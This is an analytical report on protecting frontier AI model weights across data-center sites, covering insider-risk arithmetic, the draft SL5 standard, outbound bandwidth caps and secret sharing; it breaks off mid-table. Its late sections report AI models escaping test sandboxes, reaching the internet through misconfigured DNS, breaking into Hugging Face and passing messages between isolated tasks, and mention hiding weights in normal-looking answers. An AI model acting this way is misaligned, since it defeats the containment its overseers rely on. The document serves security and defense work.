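Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to be better protected, all else equal, because it would have more money and closer government help. But they are unsure whether its weights would be safer overall, partly because a single project might provoke stronger attacks. They add that a government could provide or require strong security at several projects, and that research could make it cheaper. Their note, which they call rough, is about separate organizations. Ten sites belonging to one developer can share a security team and software, so merging sites probably helps less than merging companies.

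Suppose, by the same reasoning, that every campus has 100 entry points, such as gates, outside links and local suppliers, plus one for each megawatt of equipment. A single 1,000 MW campus then has 1,100 entry points, while ten 100 MW campuses have 2,000 between them. In this model, concentrating the same total capacity always results in fewer entry points. The single campus would have more than the ten only if concentrating the chips led the developer to expand it beyond 1,900 MW.

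The comparison changes if only some machines have access to the weights. If every machine on the 1,000 MW campus has access, all 1,100 entry points could lead a thief to a copy. A developer that keeps its frontier weights at two isolated 100 MW sites has only 400 such entry points, however many chips it has elsewhere. It might instead isolate a 100 MW section of the large campus, which would leave 200 entry points if an intruder elsewhere on the campus could not get into that section.

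## How extra sites widen insider access

An insider is someone with legitimate access who steals, sabotages or helps an outsider, willingly or under pressure. Opening a site adds hundreds of possible insiders, including guards, suppliers' engineers and the technicians who replace broken servers. However, most of them could wreck equipment more easily than they could copy weights, and many of the people best placed to steal weights or ideas don't work at a data center.

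### Who can reach what

Microsoft says one data center needs more than 27 types of job. The company's datacenter technicians set up, configure and upgrade the servers, while its critical environment technicians look after cooling, power and security equipment. The table groups the people with access by what they could do using that access.

| Group | What they can reach | What another site adds |
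|---|---|---|
| Server technicians | Servers, cables, drives and spare parts. They could plant a device or swap a component. | A new team |
| Building technicians | Cooling, power and alarms. They could shut the campus down. | A new team |
| Guards | Doors, badges and cameras. They could let an intruder in. | A new team |
| Builders | Walls, ducts and cable routes. They could hide a device before the servers arrive. | Thousands of people for a few years |
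| Vendors | The equipment they service, often with their own diagnostic tools | More visits, often by new local firms |
| Network staff | Routers and fiber links. They could copy traffic or loosen a limit on outgoing data. | A few people |
| Remote administrators | Potentially every machine at every site, through management software | Few or none |

A technician who removes an encrypted drive can't read it, and one who plants a device still has to get terabytes of data out of the building. Site staff are therefore probably most useful to a thief when they help hackers elsewhere. A remote administrator may be able to copy the weights without help, and a developer needs about as many remote administrators for one campus as for ten.

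Most builders leave before any model weights arrive. On a growing campus, though, construction continues beside running servers, and the owner may not know everybody on site. Sean Goldhammer of the Workers Defense Project, quoted by TIME (2026), blames frequent safety violations at sites like Stargate on an extensive network of contractors. That network would also make it hard to trace who had worked on a particular wall or cable duct.

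### How many people a large campus needs

Microsoft (2026) gives the best staffing figures, which are for its Fairwater campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. The figures for Oracle's two campuses are company or local estimates.

| Campus | Builders | Staff once running |
|---|---|---|
| Fairwater, Wisconsin | Nearly 10,000 over two years | Nearly 550 for the first facility, about 800 with the second |
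| Stargate Abilene, Texas | More than 6,400 on site each day | About 300, or nearly 1,700 with a nearby expansion |
| Project Jupiter, New Mexico | About 4,000 | Up to 1,500 |

These staffing forecasts are unreliable, partly because companies use them to win local support. The lower Abilene estimate comes from Construction Owners and the higher one from Oracle (2025). In New Mexico, the Albuquerque Journal reports that the builders first predicted up to 750 permanent positions and Oracle later doubled that forecast. Microsoft's (2025) forecast for Wisconsin was more accurate. It expected about 500 employees and contractors by the end of 2026 and had nearly 550 by June.

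The Wisconsin figures also suggest how much staff a shared campus saves. The first facility needs 550 people, but the second, beside it, should add only about 250. If the two are similar in size, roughly 300 of the first 550 people do work that both facilities can share. At that rate, ten such facilities would need about 2,800 people on one campus and 5,500 on ten separate ones. This is a long extrapolation from two numbers, one of them a forecast. But it fits the expectation that splitting up a campus duplicates guards and managers more than server technicians.

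### The odds of at least one insider

If spies have an independent 0.1% chance each year of recruiting any given employee, the chance that they recruit at least one of n employees in a year is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That comes to 4.9% for 50 people and 39% for 500. It is 94% for the 2,800 people on the single large campus and 99.6% for the 5,500 on ten campuses.

The expected number of recruits is more informative at this size. It is 2.8 a year at the single campus and 5.5 across the ten, so concentration halves the number of recruits, but the developer would still almost certainly have some. A developer that accepts the 0.1% figure should plan for corrupt employees at any large site and focus on limiting what each can do.

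Nobody knows what fraction of site workers are malicious insiders. About four million Americans are eligible for access to classified information, and prosecutors charge only a handful each year with espionage, or around one in a million. At that rate, the chance of at least one insider among 5,500 people would be about 0.5%. The rate at a frontier campus is probably higher, because some spies escape detection, many site workers have had only a basic background check, and a foreign intelligence service might focus on a few valuable buildings. The chance of an insider across ten campuses could therefore lie almost anywhere between negligible and certain.

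Headcount matters most when the group is small and each member has real power over the weights. RAND's SL3 rule allows at most 20 people to make copies. If each has a 0.1% chance of being recruited in a given year, the chance that at least one is recruited is 2%. If a developer appointed 20 such people at each of ten sites, it would have 200, and the chance would rise to 18%. It could avoid that increase by having the same 20 people control copying at every site.

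### Two people at every post

A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post day and night takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Holidays, illness and training raise this to about five. Keeping two people at a post at all times therefore takes about ten people per post at every site.

The table compares one guarded post at a single site with one at each of ten sites, still using the 0.1% rate. A post with one guard on duty fails if spies recruit any of its five guards, and a post with two on duty fails if spies recruit at least two of its ten. The last column adds a 5% chance that a corrupt guard recruits a colleague.

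| Arrangement | Guards | Annual chance that a post fails | With a 5% chance of winning over a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site, one guard on duty | 5 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Ten sites, one guard on duty at each | 50 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| One site, two guards on duty | 10 | 0.0045% | 0.05% |
| Ten sites, two guards on duty at each | 100 | 0.045% | 0.5% |

If spies recruit each guard independently, ten sites with paired guards are about eleven times safer than one site with single guards. If a corrupt guard sometimes persuades a colleague, the two arrangements are about equally safe. With the same guarding at each site, ten sites carry about ten times the risk of one in every case, but a developer can offset that by paying for 100 guards instead of five.

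The calculation counts two corrupt guards as a failure even if they never share a shift. If ten guards worked in fixed pairs, two corrupt ones would be partners only one time in nine. Rotation eventually puts them together, but it also keeps partners from building the trust they would need to conspire, and an outsider would find its timing harder to predict.

### Which defenses a developer can share between sites

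*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes detailed personnel rules for protecting the most valuable weights. It is a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that works with AI companies, data center operators and government specialists. The draft places every system with network access to protected weights inside "Red Zones", hardened areas built like government facilities for secret intelligence.

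Staff with the highest clearance may enter a Red Zone without an escort, but two authorized people must be present at all times. Anyone else, including a vendor's engineer, needs a cleared escort throughout the visit, and the site must log what the visitor does. A developer that divides its chips among more sites therefore needs more cleared staff. On a large campus with 20 outside technicians in the Red Zone at any hour, five escorts might each watch four of them, and filling those five posts around the clock takes 25 cleared people. If the developer splits the work among ten campuses, each has two visitors at a time but still needs two cleared people present, so the developer must fill 20 posts with 100 cleared people.

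Dual authorization is much easier to share among sites. It requires two people to approve a sensitive command, such as copying the weights, and the system can enforce this by giving each person only part of a cryptographic key. Under the draft, at least one approver for any operation on weights must have the highest clearance. The same approvers could handle requests from twenty sites, but two corrupt approvers could then release the weights from any of those sites. Waiting for approval can also delay an urgent response to a fire or accident.

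Monitoring can be only partly centralized. The Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices* recommends insider-threat detection programs, and a central team can examine login records from every site. But according to the NIST guidance, some insider crimes follow months of visible resentment or conflict at work, which a local manager is more likely to notice than an analyst at another site. Location also affects what the developer may lawfully monitor. Thiergart and colleagues list California and Illinois as states whose privacy laws may make monitoring difficult, so a developer with sites in many states may not be able to use one set of rules.

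Confidential computing reduces the number of people who need this much supervision, because a technician can replace a server without gaining access to the weights. The developer can design such a system once and use it at every site, but commercial versions don't yet guard against the physical access that technicians have.

### The draft standard's five levels of clearance

It would be slow and intrusive to vet every employee as thoroughly as a custodian of model weights, so Thiergart and colleagues assign each job one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5. All employees fill in a long background questionnaire modeled on the form for US government clearances, and the requirements increase with access.

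| Level | Main obligations | Additional checks |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Confidentiality agreement and consent to monitoring | Periodic criminal-record checks and account audits |
| SenL-3 | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs | Closer monitoring |
| SenL-4 | Giving notice of travel, accepting dual authorization | Interviews with the employee and with references |
| SenL-5 | Special rules for weight custodians, restrictions after leaving | Intensive monitoring of work on protected systems |

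Employers repeat the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. The draft also treats misaligned AI models, which might sabotage research or copy themselves to outside systems, as a separate kind of insider.

Thiergart and colleagues call this system the strongest feasible private substitute for government clearances, but they doubt that it is strong enough, and the first open question in their draft is whether private vetting can suffice. A private employer can check applicants only against sources it may lawfully use, which exclude intelligence files that might reveal a foreign recruiter's interest in them. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, apparently a later working version of the rule, offers a choice between the SenL system and a formal government partnership, and describes the partnership as stronger.

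A company can't obtain security clearances on its own. RAND explains that a US agency must sponsor the applicant and the applicant's duties must require classified information, but a company's weights are not normally classified. In *Security*, a 2025 talk, Thiergart said that the clearance process is too slow for AI companies and that many of their technical staff are not US citizens.

State law is another obstacle to vetting. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes a California law that requires employers who buy a background investigation to tell the applicant its scope and offer a copy. One witness told the Senate that this can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because they shouldn't show a counterintelligence assessment to its subject. A June 2026 presidential memorandum may offer a way around this. It directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the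 intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, which may include help with vetting. The government could then keep the sensitive findings and send the company only a recommendation.

Just Security also favors graded vetting, with the most scrutiny for the few employees who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards. It argues against excluding foreigners, since about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. That argument is about researchers, but staffing sites poses a similar problem, because a developer with ten campuses needs more SenL-5 staff than a developer with one and may have to recruit them in places with few suitable candidates. If government help with vetting is limited, those extra applicants will compete for it with the people who build the models.

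### Known thefts by insiders

The best-documented case at a frontier developer is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he was negotiating to become chief technology officer of a Chinese startup, and he later founded his own company. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

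A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that he knew or intended that China's government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stood, and by October Ding was appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. That month the State Department sanctioned his company and four entities connected with the investment firm MiraclePlus.

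The material described the hardware and software that let Google's data centers train large models. Ding had access to it through the company network, so he didn't need to work in a data center and could have taken the same files however many campuses Google had. Prosecutors also alleged that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google office while Ding was in China. The draft SL5 standard tries to prevent this with pairs of interlocking doors and more than one form of identification, but it requires these only at the entrances to Red Zones.

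Two earlier cases involving self-driving cars also concerned engineers. Anthony Levandowski, formerly of Google, pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing a trade secret. He received an 18-month sentence, but President Trump pardoned him before he served it. Xiaolang Zhang, formerly of Apple, pleaded guilty to a similar charge in 2022. None of these three cases involved frontier model weights or data center staff.

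Three cases are too few to establish that engineers are the greater danger. Courts see only the people who get caught, and a state that recruited a technician would try to leave no trace. The motives also differ, because an engineer can use stolen documents to start a company or get a better job, while a technician has little use for an encryption key without a buyer. The cases are therefore decent evidence about theft for personal gain but poor evidence about espionage. The judge called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Even so, he was not arrested until 22 months after the first uploads, and a professional would presumably be harder to catch.

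If many potential thieves are engineers, adding sites increases the insider risk less than a count of site staff suggests. A developer with 200 engineers and ten site workers per campus who can reach the weights has 210 potential thieves with one campus and 300 with ten. If each has a 0.1% chance of being recruited in a given year, the chance that at least one is recruited rises from 19% to 26%. The developer might reduce its risk more by halving the number of engineers with access than by closing nine of its ten campuses.

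### Ideas that no data center contains

Concentrating chips does even less to protect the techniques for building better models, which RAND calls algorithmic insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, nearly a threefold gain each year. A competitor that obtained a year's worth of such techniques could get roughly the same results with a third of the chips, without taking any model weights.

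Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to steal insights. The experts they consulted rated human spying and careless staff as highly feasible routes for every class of attacker, from amateurs to leading states. An employee might accidentally reveal an idea in a conference talk or at dinner. Consolidating sites would help only to a limited extent, by reducing the number of technicians near the training code and the weights, from which some of the code's methods can be worked out. Just as many researchers would still know the ideas.

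The main defense is compartmentalization, which means giving people only the information they need for their own work. If 1,000 researchers all know the same ten valuable ideas, and spies have a 0.1% chance per year of recruiting each researcher, the spies have a 63% chance of learning all ten ideas within a year. If each idea is known to only 100 researchers and nobody knows more than one, the chance of losing any particular idea falls to 9.5%. Spies still have a 63% chance of learning at least one idea, but each recruit can reveal only one.

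This defense slows research, because people cannot combine ideas they don't know about. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the conflict between security and productivity to be worse for insights than for weights. Their two highest levels include limits on researchers' travel and communication, shielded facilities, and vetting to government standards. A developer might therefore reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and only the second level for its insights. It could also try to move its researchers onto the same guarded campus as the chips, but Thiergart expects frontier engineers to be extremely hard to move to the desert.

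## Whether the highest level of weight security requires few sites

A developer can have several sites and still meet SL5, the level meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. The SL5 Task Force's draft standard does not limit the number of sites, but it restricts how fast data can leave any place that holds protected weights, which makes it very hard to train one model at several sites at once. A developer that followed the draft would probably train each of its most valuable models at a single site and could then store and run the finished models at others.

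### The case for very few sites

SL5 is meant to stop attackers with up to 1,000 specialists and $1 billion, which is less than 3% of the cost of a one-gigawatt campus. These attackers can spend their whole budget on the site with the weakest defenses, so every site that holds the weights has to meet the full SL5 standard.

Thiergart and colleagues set detailed, demanding rules for the Red Zones, the hardened areas around protected weights. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, with windows only where safety codes require them. Shielding must stop radio signals from leaking out, and separate power equipment must prevent a spy from learning about the work inside by measuring the power line. Nobody may bring in a wireless device, camera or microphone. If staff leave protected material unlocked, guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes.

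Governments usually build such areas for people and documents, which take up far less space than an AI cluster. Under the draft, racks that process protected models also need their own shielding, which has to weaken escaping signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion. At 72 chips per rack, a cluster of 100,000 chips would need nearly 1,400 shielded racks. Their cooling pipes would have to pass through the outer wall without leaving a gap in the barrier.

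The chips are another obstacle because they have to protect the weights even when an attacker controls the server around them or has physical access to the hardware. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor for part of this protection. Chip companies need years to add such features, so developers have to ask for them long before they buy. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, reports leading firms' estimates that hardware able to resist tampering by the strongest states is 18 months to four years away.

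All this will make SL5 computing scarce, but how many sites a developer should have also depends on which costs rise with each additional site.

| Requirement | What its cost mostly depends on |
|---|---|
| Chips with built-in protection | One design effort, then the number of chips |
| Shielded racks and rooms | The number of racks |
| Guards, alarms, secure entrances, cleared staff on duty | The number of sites |
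| Encryption devices between sites | The number of links |
| Checking outside data for hidden attacks | The amount of data, if one team serves every site |

A shortage of suitable chips limits how much SL5 computing a developer can have, not how many sites it can use. If only 100,000 chips are available, the developer can put them all in one place or split them among four. The shortage of qualified people is a better argument for few sites, because each site needs its own guards and cleared staff.

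### What the draft allows

The draft describes one network inside another. The outer one, the SL5 Network, has an air gap, meaning it has no connection to any outside network. It can still cover several sites, including distant data centers and an office in a city such as San Francisco. Each link between sites passes through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one device doesn't expose the traffic. Every site has to meet all the SL5 rules.

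The weight enclaves inside this network hold all the systems with direct access to protected weights. Developers use the enclaves to train, fine-tune and run their models, and to study the models' internal workings. An enclave runs only software that staff have tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody can write and run code in it interactively. When a protected model designs a research experiment, the experiment runs on confined machines outside the enclave.

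The table gives the draft's rules on location.

| Question | Answer in the draft |
|---|---|
| How many sites can the SL5 Network have? | Any number, if each meets every rule |
| How many weight enclaves can a developer have? | Any number |
| Can one enclave extend over two facilities? | No |
| Can a network link join two enclaves directly? | No |
| How can full weights move between enclaves? | On encrypted physical media, such as drives |
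| Can one training run use several enclaves? | No rule forbids it, but it may prove infeasible |
| Can the public reach a model in an enclave over the internet? | No |

It is less clear what counts as one place. A large campus has several buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues have not decided whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. They also require hardened, alarmed conduits for any enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone, even if it is encrypted. Elsewhere they describe these conduits as a measure for nearby connections, so a developer could not easily tell how the rule applies to a 1,000 km link.

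The ban on direct links between enclaves may also change. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether any encryption, even with several devices in a row, can protect a long-distance link from the strongest states. They invite evidence and say it could change the requirements. If they become convinced that such links are safe, a later version could drop the ban, which is the main obstacle to training across sites.

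### The arithmetic of the outbound cap

An enclave has to send some data to the rest of the SL5 Network, such as a model's answers. The draft requires hardware that caps the speed of this outbound traffic. Unlike a monitoring system, the cap works even when nobody has noticed the intruder. The developer can calculate it from the size of the weights and the shortest time in which a thief should be able to copy them:

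cap in bits per second = 8 × size in bytes ÷ time in seconds

If copying two terabytes (16 trillion bits) has to take a year (about 31.6 million seconds), the cap is about 0.5 megabits per second, slower than almost any home internet connection. Thiergart and colleagues do not specify a value for the cap, because it depends on the model and on how much risk the developer accepts.

| Size of the weights | Time to copy them | Cap (megabits per second) |
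|---|---|---|
| 2 TB | 3 months | 2.0 |
| 2 TB | 1 year | 0.5 |
| 2 TB | 5 years | 0.1 |
| 2 TB | 20 years | 0.025 |
| 10 TB | 1 year | 2.5 |

A one-year limit is longer than the three to ten months that stolen weights probably stay useful. For SL4, RAND suggested capping outbound data at 5% of the weights' size per year, which matches the 20-year row. A developer that chose one year for its SL5 enclave would therefore have a looser cap than RAND suggested for SL4.

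An enclave capped at 0.5 megabits per second can send out more than 10,000 words of plain text per second, enough for about 2,500 people reading continuously. That is far too little for a service with millions of users. If each of 100,000 chips produced 1,000 tokens (word fragments of about four characters) per second, sending out the answers would require more than 6,000 times the bandwidth allowed. Research by large numbers of AI agents could also exceed the cap. Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing the output by removing a model's written reasoning from its answers, summarizing results before they leave, or sending out only a plan for an experiment and having a weaker model carry it out.

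One weakness of the cap is that a thief could shrink the file before copying it. Rounding each weight from 16 bits to four usually leaves a model that still works fairly well, and it would cut the copying time from a year to three months. The thief would need a way to run the shrinking program inside the enclave, which runs only signed code. To be safe, though, the developer should base the cap on the smallest copy worth stealing.

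As under RAND's SL4 limit, the developer would have to divide one allowance among all the enclaves that hold the same weights. With ten enclaves and a one-year limit, each could send only 0.05 megabits per second. Dispersal under the draft would therefore restrict useful work, because each added enclave would reduce the share of the allowance left for the others.

The cap also doesn't prevent distillation, since 0.5 megabits per second still allows more than five gigabytes of text to leave every day. An intruder who controls the machines could also hide pieces of the weights in answers that look normal. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking those answers so that such theft would take days or years instead of minutes or hours. The scheme is meant to take a developer from SL3 to SL4 and provide a basis for SL5.

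### Training one model at several enclaves

When several sites train one model in the usual way, each site processes different data and calculates how the weights should change. The sites then combine their results before the next step. A full set of changes takes up about as much space as the weights, so a bandwidth cap that makes the weights take a year to steal also makes a single exchange between two sites take about a year. A large training run has many thousands of steps, each of which requires an exchange.

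A courier carrying one 2-terabyte drive per day moves as much data as a link of 185 megabits per second, or 365 times the cap. Thiergart and colleagues give the speculative example of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which enclaves exchange their changes by courier once a day. In a 100-day run, the enclaves would combine their results only 100 times. Training methods that need less communication might make this workable.

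It would also put a lot of sensitive data on the road. If nine enclaves each sent a drive to a tenth enclave every day and received one back, couriers would carry 1,800 drives in 100 days. Even with encryption, each trip would give a spy another chance to swap a drive or recruit a courier.

The draft therefore strongly favors one site per training run, which is a weaker requirement than one site per developer. How far several sites would set a developer back depends on the size of its largest run. If a developer wants to use all its SL5 chips for one run but splits them between two equal sites, the run can use only half. Since the capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months, this puts the developer about seven months behind a rival with all its chips at one site. With five equal sites, it would be about 16 months behind.

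Few developers devote all their chips to one run. The hypothetical developer with 1,000 MW used only 200 MW to train its next model. If it had five 200 MW sites, it could do the whole run at one of them and lose nothing. It could also build one large site for training and several smaller ones for everything else.

The 500 MW that this developer uses to answer the public's queries could not be on the SL5 Network, since the network has no outside connections. If the developer offers a model to the public from ordinary data centers, a thief can steal the weights there, and an SL5 enclave elsewhere adds little protection. SL5 is therefore most useful for models that a developer keeps to itself, which is the situation Thiergart and colleagues have in mind. Their main example is a company whose AI is close to doing AI research without human help, at which point the company would earn more by using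 the model for its own research than by offering it to customers.

### Running finished models at SL5

In 2024, after interviewing 32 experts, RAND concluded that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers. It estimated that the necessary measures might take about five years to develop and deploy. In the meantime, it recommended work on isolated networks for training and research, physical bandwidth limits, and hardware that holds the weights and only answers queries. In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart still listed as an open question whether developers could run models for users at SL5.

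RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) gives a partial answer. It proposes buildings designed only to run trained models at SL5, using three main techniques:

- Partitioning divides the system into separate parts, so that an attacker who breaks into one doesn't automatically reach the others.
- Data diodes are links that physically carry data in only one direction. A fiber with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other is a simple example. Queries can enter through one diode and answers can leave through another, so an intruder cannot use the incoming link to send anything out.
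- Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design does what its specification says. The proposal applies it to the rules for passing data between the parts and to the most critical components, down to their circuits.

According to RAND, developers could build such a center today with proven technologies. RAND also recommends starting work on detailed designs and prototypes, so this is a judgment about the components. A mathematical proof covers only what the specification describes, so proving that a circuit never sends a key to the outgoing link doesn't rule out that a guard has taken a bribe.

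The two RAND reports are consistent because the 2026 design gives up most of what makes an online service useful in order to be secure. It has limited connections and fixed software, and few people may enter the building. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and says its limits rule out many other uses. The 2024 judgment therefore still applies to online services with millions of users.

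The word "today" is harder to reconcile with the estimate that hardware the strongest states cannot tamper with will take 18 months to four years. The restricted access may explain part of the difference, because a chip needs less built-in protection if attackers cannot get near it. *AI Security Priorities* goes further and proposes a chip that can perform only the operations needed to run a model, with no general-purpose commands that a thief could use to copy the weights. Such a chip would suit a center with fixed software but could not be used for training.

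Running models is easier to spread across secure centers than training them, because a finished model changes only when the developer replaces it. A developer that released four new versions a year could supply ten centers with 40 deliveries of encrypted drives a year, and the centers would not need to exchange anything with each other. But each center would hold another full copy of the weights, a risk the proposal does not remove.

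*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives another reason to keep the number of sites low. If countries agreed to limit what AI systems do, inspectors would have to monitor every running copy. To solve this, the paper proposes confining the weights to the data center that trained the model and perhaps a few others, under security that another country could verify.

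### Identical sites, distant engineers and slower research

A developer that makes its SL5 sites identical pays only once to develop the chips, building plans and signed software, so a second site would cost much less than the first. A second site could still add noticeably to the risk of theft, because an attacker with $1 billion could afford a separate effort to recruit insiders at each site.

Under the draft, an engineer can work from an office in San Francisco with a model in a distant enclave, as long as the office is also a Red Zone. This makes engineers' reluctance to move to a remote campus less of a problem. A Red Zone office is a shielded room, usually without windows, where staff cannot bring their phones, and the requirement rules out working from home. The stricter measures for protecting research ideas impose similar limits, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that some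 of these measures might need government support and years of preparation.

Such an office needs no copy of the weights, and the outbound cap still limits what it can receive. However, an intruder there would be inside the air gap. The engineers' preferences therefore add places to guard but no enclaves.

A more general objection is that SL5 slows research. Staff have to test and sign all code before it can run in an enclave, so if an experiment that used to take two days now takes three, a team completes a third fewer of them. Nobody has published measurements of this slowdown at a frontier developer, but OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives an idea of the delay from adding stronger barriers to an existing system. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks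 while it hardened its research systems. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. The company paused again for 11 days from September 20, and the two pauses together come to about 7% of a year.

Most of this burden would be the same with one site or ten, so it is a reason not to adopt SL5 too early and has little bearing on siting. To reduce it, the SL5 Task Force wants developers to prepare in advance so that they can activate SL5 within six months of deciding to, and work under looser rules until a model is dangerous or valuable enough. Developers can change procedures and network settings in that time, but they can't build a shielded facility that quickly, so they have to choose their sites years before they know whether they will need them.

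### Availability as part of the standard

Unlike RAND's original scale, the draft covers more than theft. Its stated objectives are the confidentiality, integrity and availability of protected models and research. A developer that put everything in one enclave could do badly on availability even if it guarded the weights well.

In the 2025 talk, Thiergart argued that sabotage will become more tempting once AI systems do much of the research on better AI. If two countries are level at that point, each gains more by disrupting the other than by copying it, and a developer that loses a few weeks may never catch up. Repairs could also take longer than expected. China makes many of the generators, transformers and other parts that data centers need, and a report covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* warned that it might delay shipments to an American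 developer recovering from an attack.

These risks are a good reason to have at least two enclaves at distant sites, which the draft allows. The backup would be less up to date than one connected by a fast link. If a courier takes a snapshot of the training run to the second enclave every day and arrives a day later, the developer could lose up to two days of training in a disaster, or 2% of a 100-day run, compared with at most about six hours with a link of 10 gigabits per second. Two days is still a small loss compared with the months it would take to rebuild. The second enclave also needs enough chips to continue the run, and it can use them to run finished models until a disaster happens.

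Some of the draft's protections reduce availability. The encryption devices between sites are "fail-closed", so they block all traffic if they break down. If each device works 99.9% of the time, a link that depends on one device is down for about nine hours a year, and a link that needs two is down for about 17. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet settled how to provide spares for these devices, or how to separate the power, cooling and fire suppression of distributed Red Zones. The March 2026 version is therefore far more complete on theft than on outages. A later version with detailed rules on availability would probably push developers towards more sites.

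### How close developers are in late 2026

No frontier developer is known to have reached SL5. Developers don't publish their levels, but in May 2025 Thiergart informally estimated, from talking to them, that most were completing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that the most advanced might have some SL4 measures. SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practice falls short of SL5 and that, without a change of course, developers will probably automate AI research before they reach it.

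The draft aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, which fits RAND's estimate of five years from 2024. Security staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Fluidstack contributed to it, but being acknowledged does not commit their companies to following it. Official work is at an earlier stage. In July 2026, at a workshop on AI data center security held by NIST (2026), Thiergart presented the SL5 draft and a RAND researcher presented a standard for SL3.

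OpenAI has made the clearest recent progress, in response to misbehaving models rather than the threat of theft. In July 2026, its models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In October, the company announced that its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes the resulting system.

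日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a detailed account of that document, describes three layers of isolation. A sandbox restricts what the model may do. A virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer. Network and cloud boundaries cut the whole cluster off from the internet. A central control system can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

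These layers would hinder a thief too, and Thiergart and colleagues expect defenses against misaligned models to overlap heavily with defenses against states. But the layers are weaker than an air gap, as an incident on September 20 showed. An agent working on a training task used a misconfigured domain name service to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and the company stopped the job after two and a half hours. This led to the 11-day pause, during which OpenAI investigated and added two independent layers of blocking.

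The agent sent only questions, but during the same delay of two and a half hours, a thief with a 10-gigabit-per-second link could copy 11 terabytes, or more than five copies of a 2-terabyte model. An outbound cap of 0.5 megabits per second would limit the thief to less than 0.03% of one copy.

Before it resumed training, OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new barriers. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and pass messages between tasks that should have been isolated. It is encouraging that OpenAI looked for these weaknesses and strengthened its defenses, but the findings suggest that software isolation alone would probably not stop a state with 1,000 specialists and similar models.

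Once a model leaves the research stage, OpenAI's rules differ sharply from the draft. Before the model's release, employees test it in their daily work, and it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. OpenAI relies on the model's training, automatic filters and close monitoring to prevent harm. Under the draft, a protected model could do this work only inside the air-gapped network. OpenAI would have to move its source code and research tools into that network, or limit staff to less valuable models outside it.

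Offline training also doesn't show how many sites OpenAI uses, since private links can connect several campuses that have no internet access. A developer with such links would have to remove any that directly connect two enclaves, and then fit each training run into one facility.

Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that reaching SL5 is urgent because defense and other key industries are quickly coming to depend on AI. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that developers cannot add shielded construction or specialized chips at short notice, so a developer that wants two SL5 sites by 2028 has to include them in the campuses it is designing now.

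## Techniques for using many sites without exposing whole models

A developer that cannot protect every site to the highest standard can limit what a thief would find at each one. Existing tools do this very well for stored weights but much less well for weights in use, because running or training a model normally requires all of it to be unencrypted in one place.

### Dividing a stored copy into shares

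Secret sharing turns a file into several shares. A chosen number of shares can rebuild the file, and any smaller number reveals nothing about it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. Suppose the secret is the number 7, and any three of five sites should be able to recover it:

1. The developer picks two random numbers, say 3 and 2, and forms the curve y = 7 + 3x + 2x².
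2. It gives each site one point on the curve. At x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the values of y are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72.
3. It deletes the curve.
4. To recover the secret, three sites combine their points. Only one curve of this kind passes through all three, and its value at x = 0 is 7.

A thief with two points learns nothing, because some curve connects them to every possible secret. (Real systems use arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, as on a clock, which makes this exactly true.)

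Each share is as large as the secret, so the shares of a 2-terabyte file take up 10 terabytes across five sites. A developer can instead encrypt the file, store the encrypted copy at all five sites and split only the key, typically 32 bytes, into shares. The secrecy of the weights then also depends on the cipher.

The table assumes, as before, that each site independently has a 2% annual risk of theft and a 5% annual risk of destruction.

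| Arrangement | Annual chance of theft | Annual chance of losing the weights |
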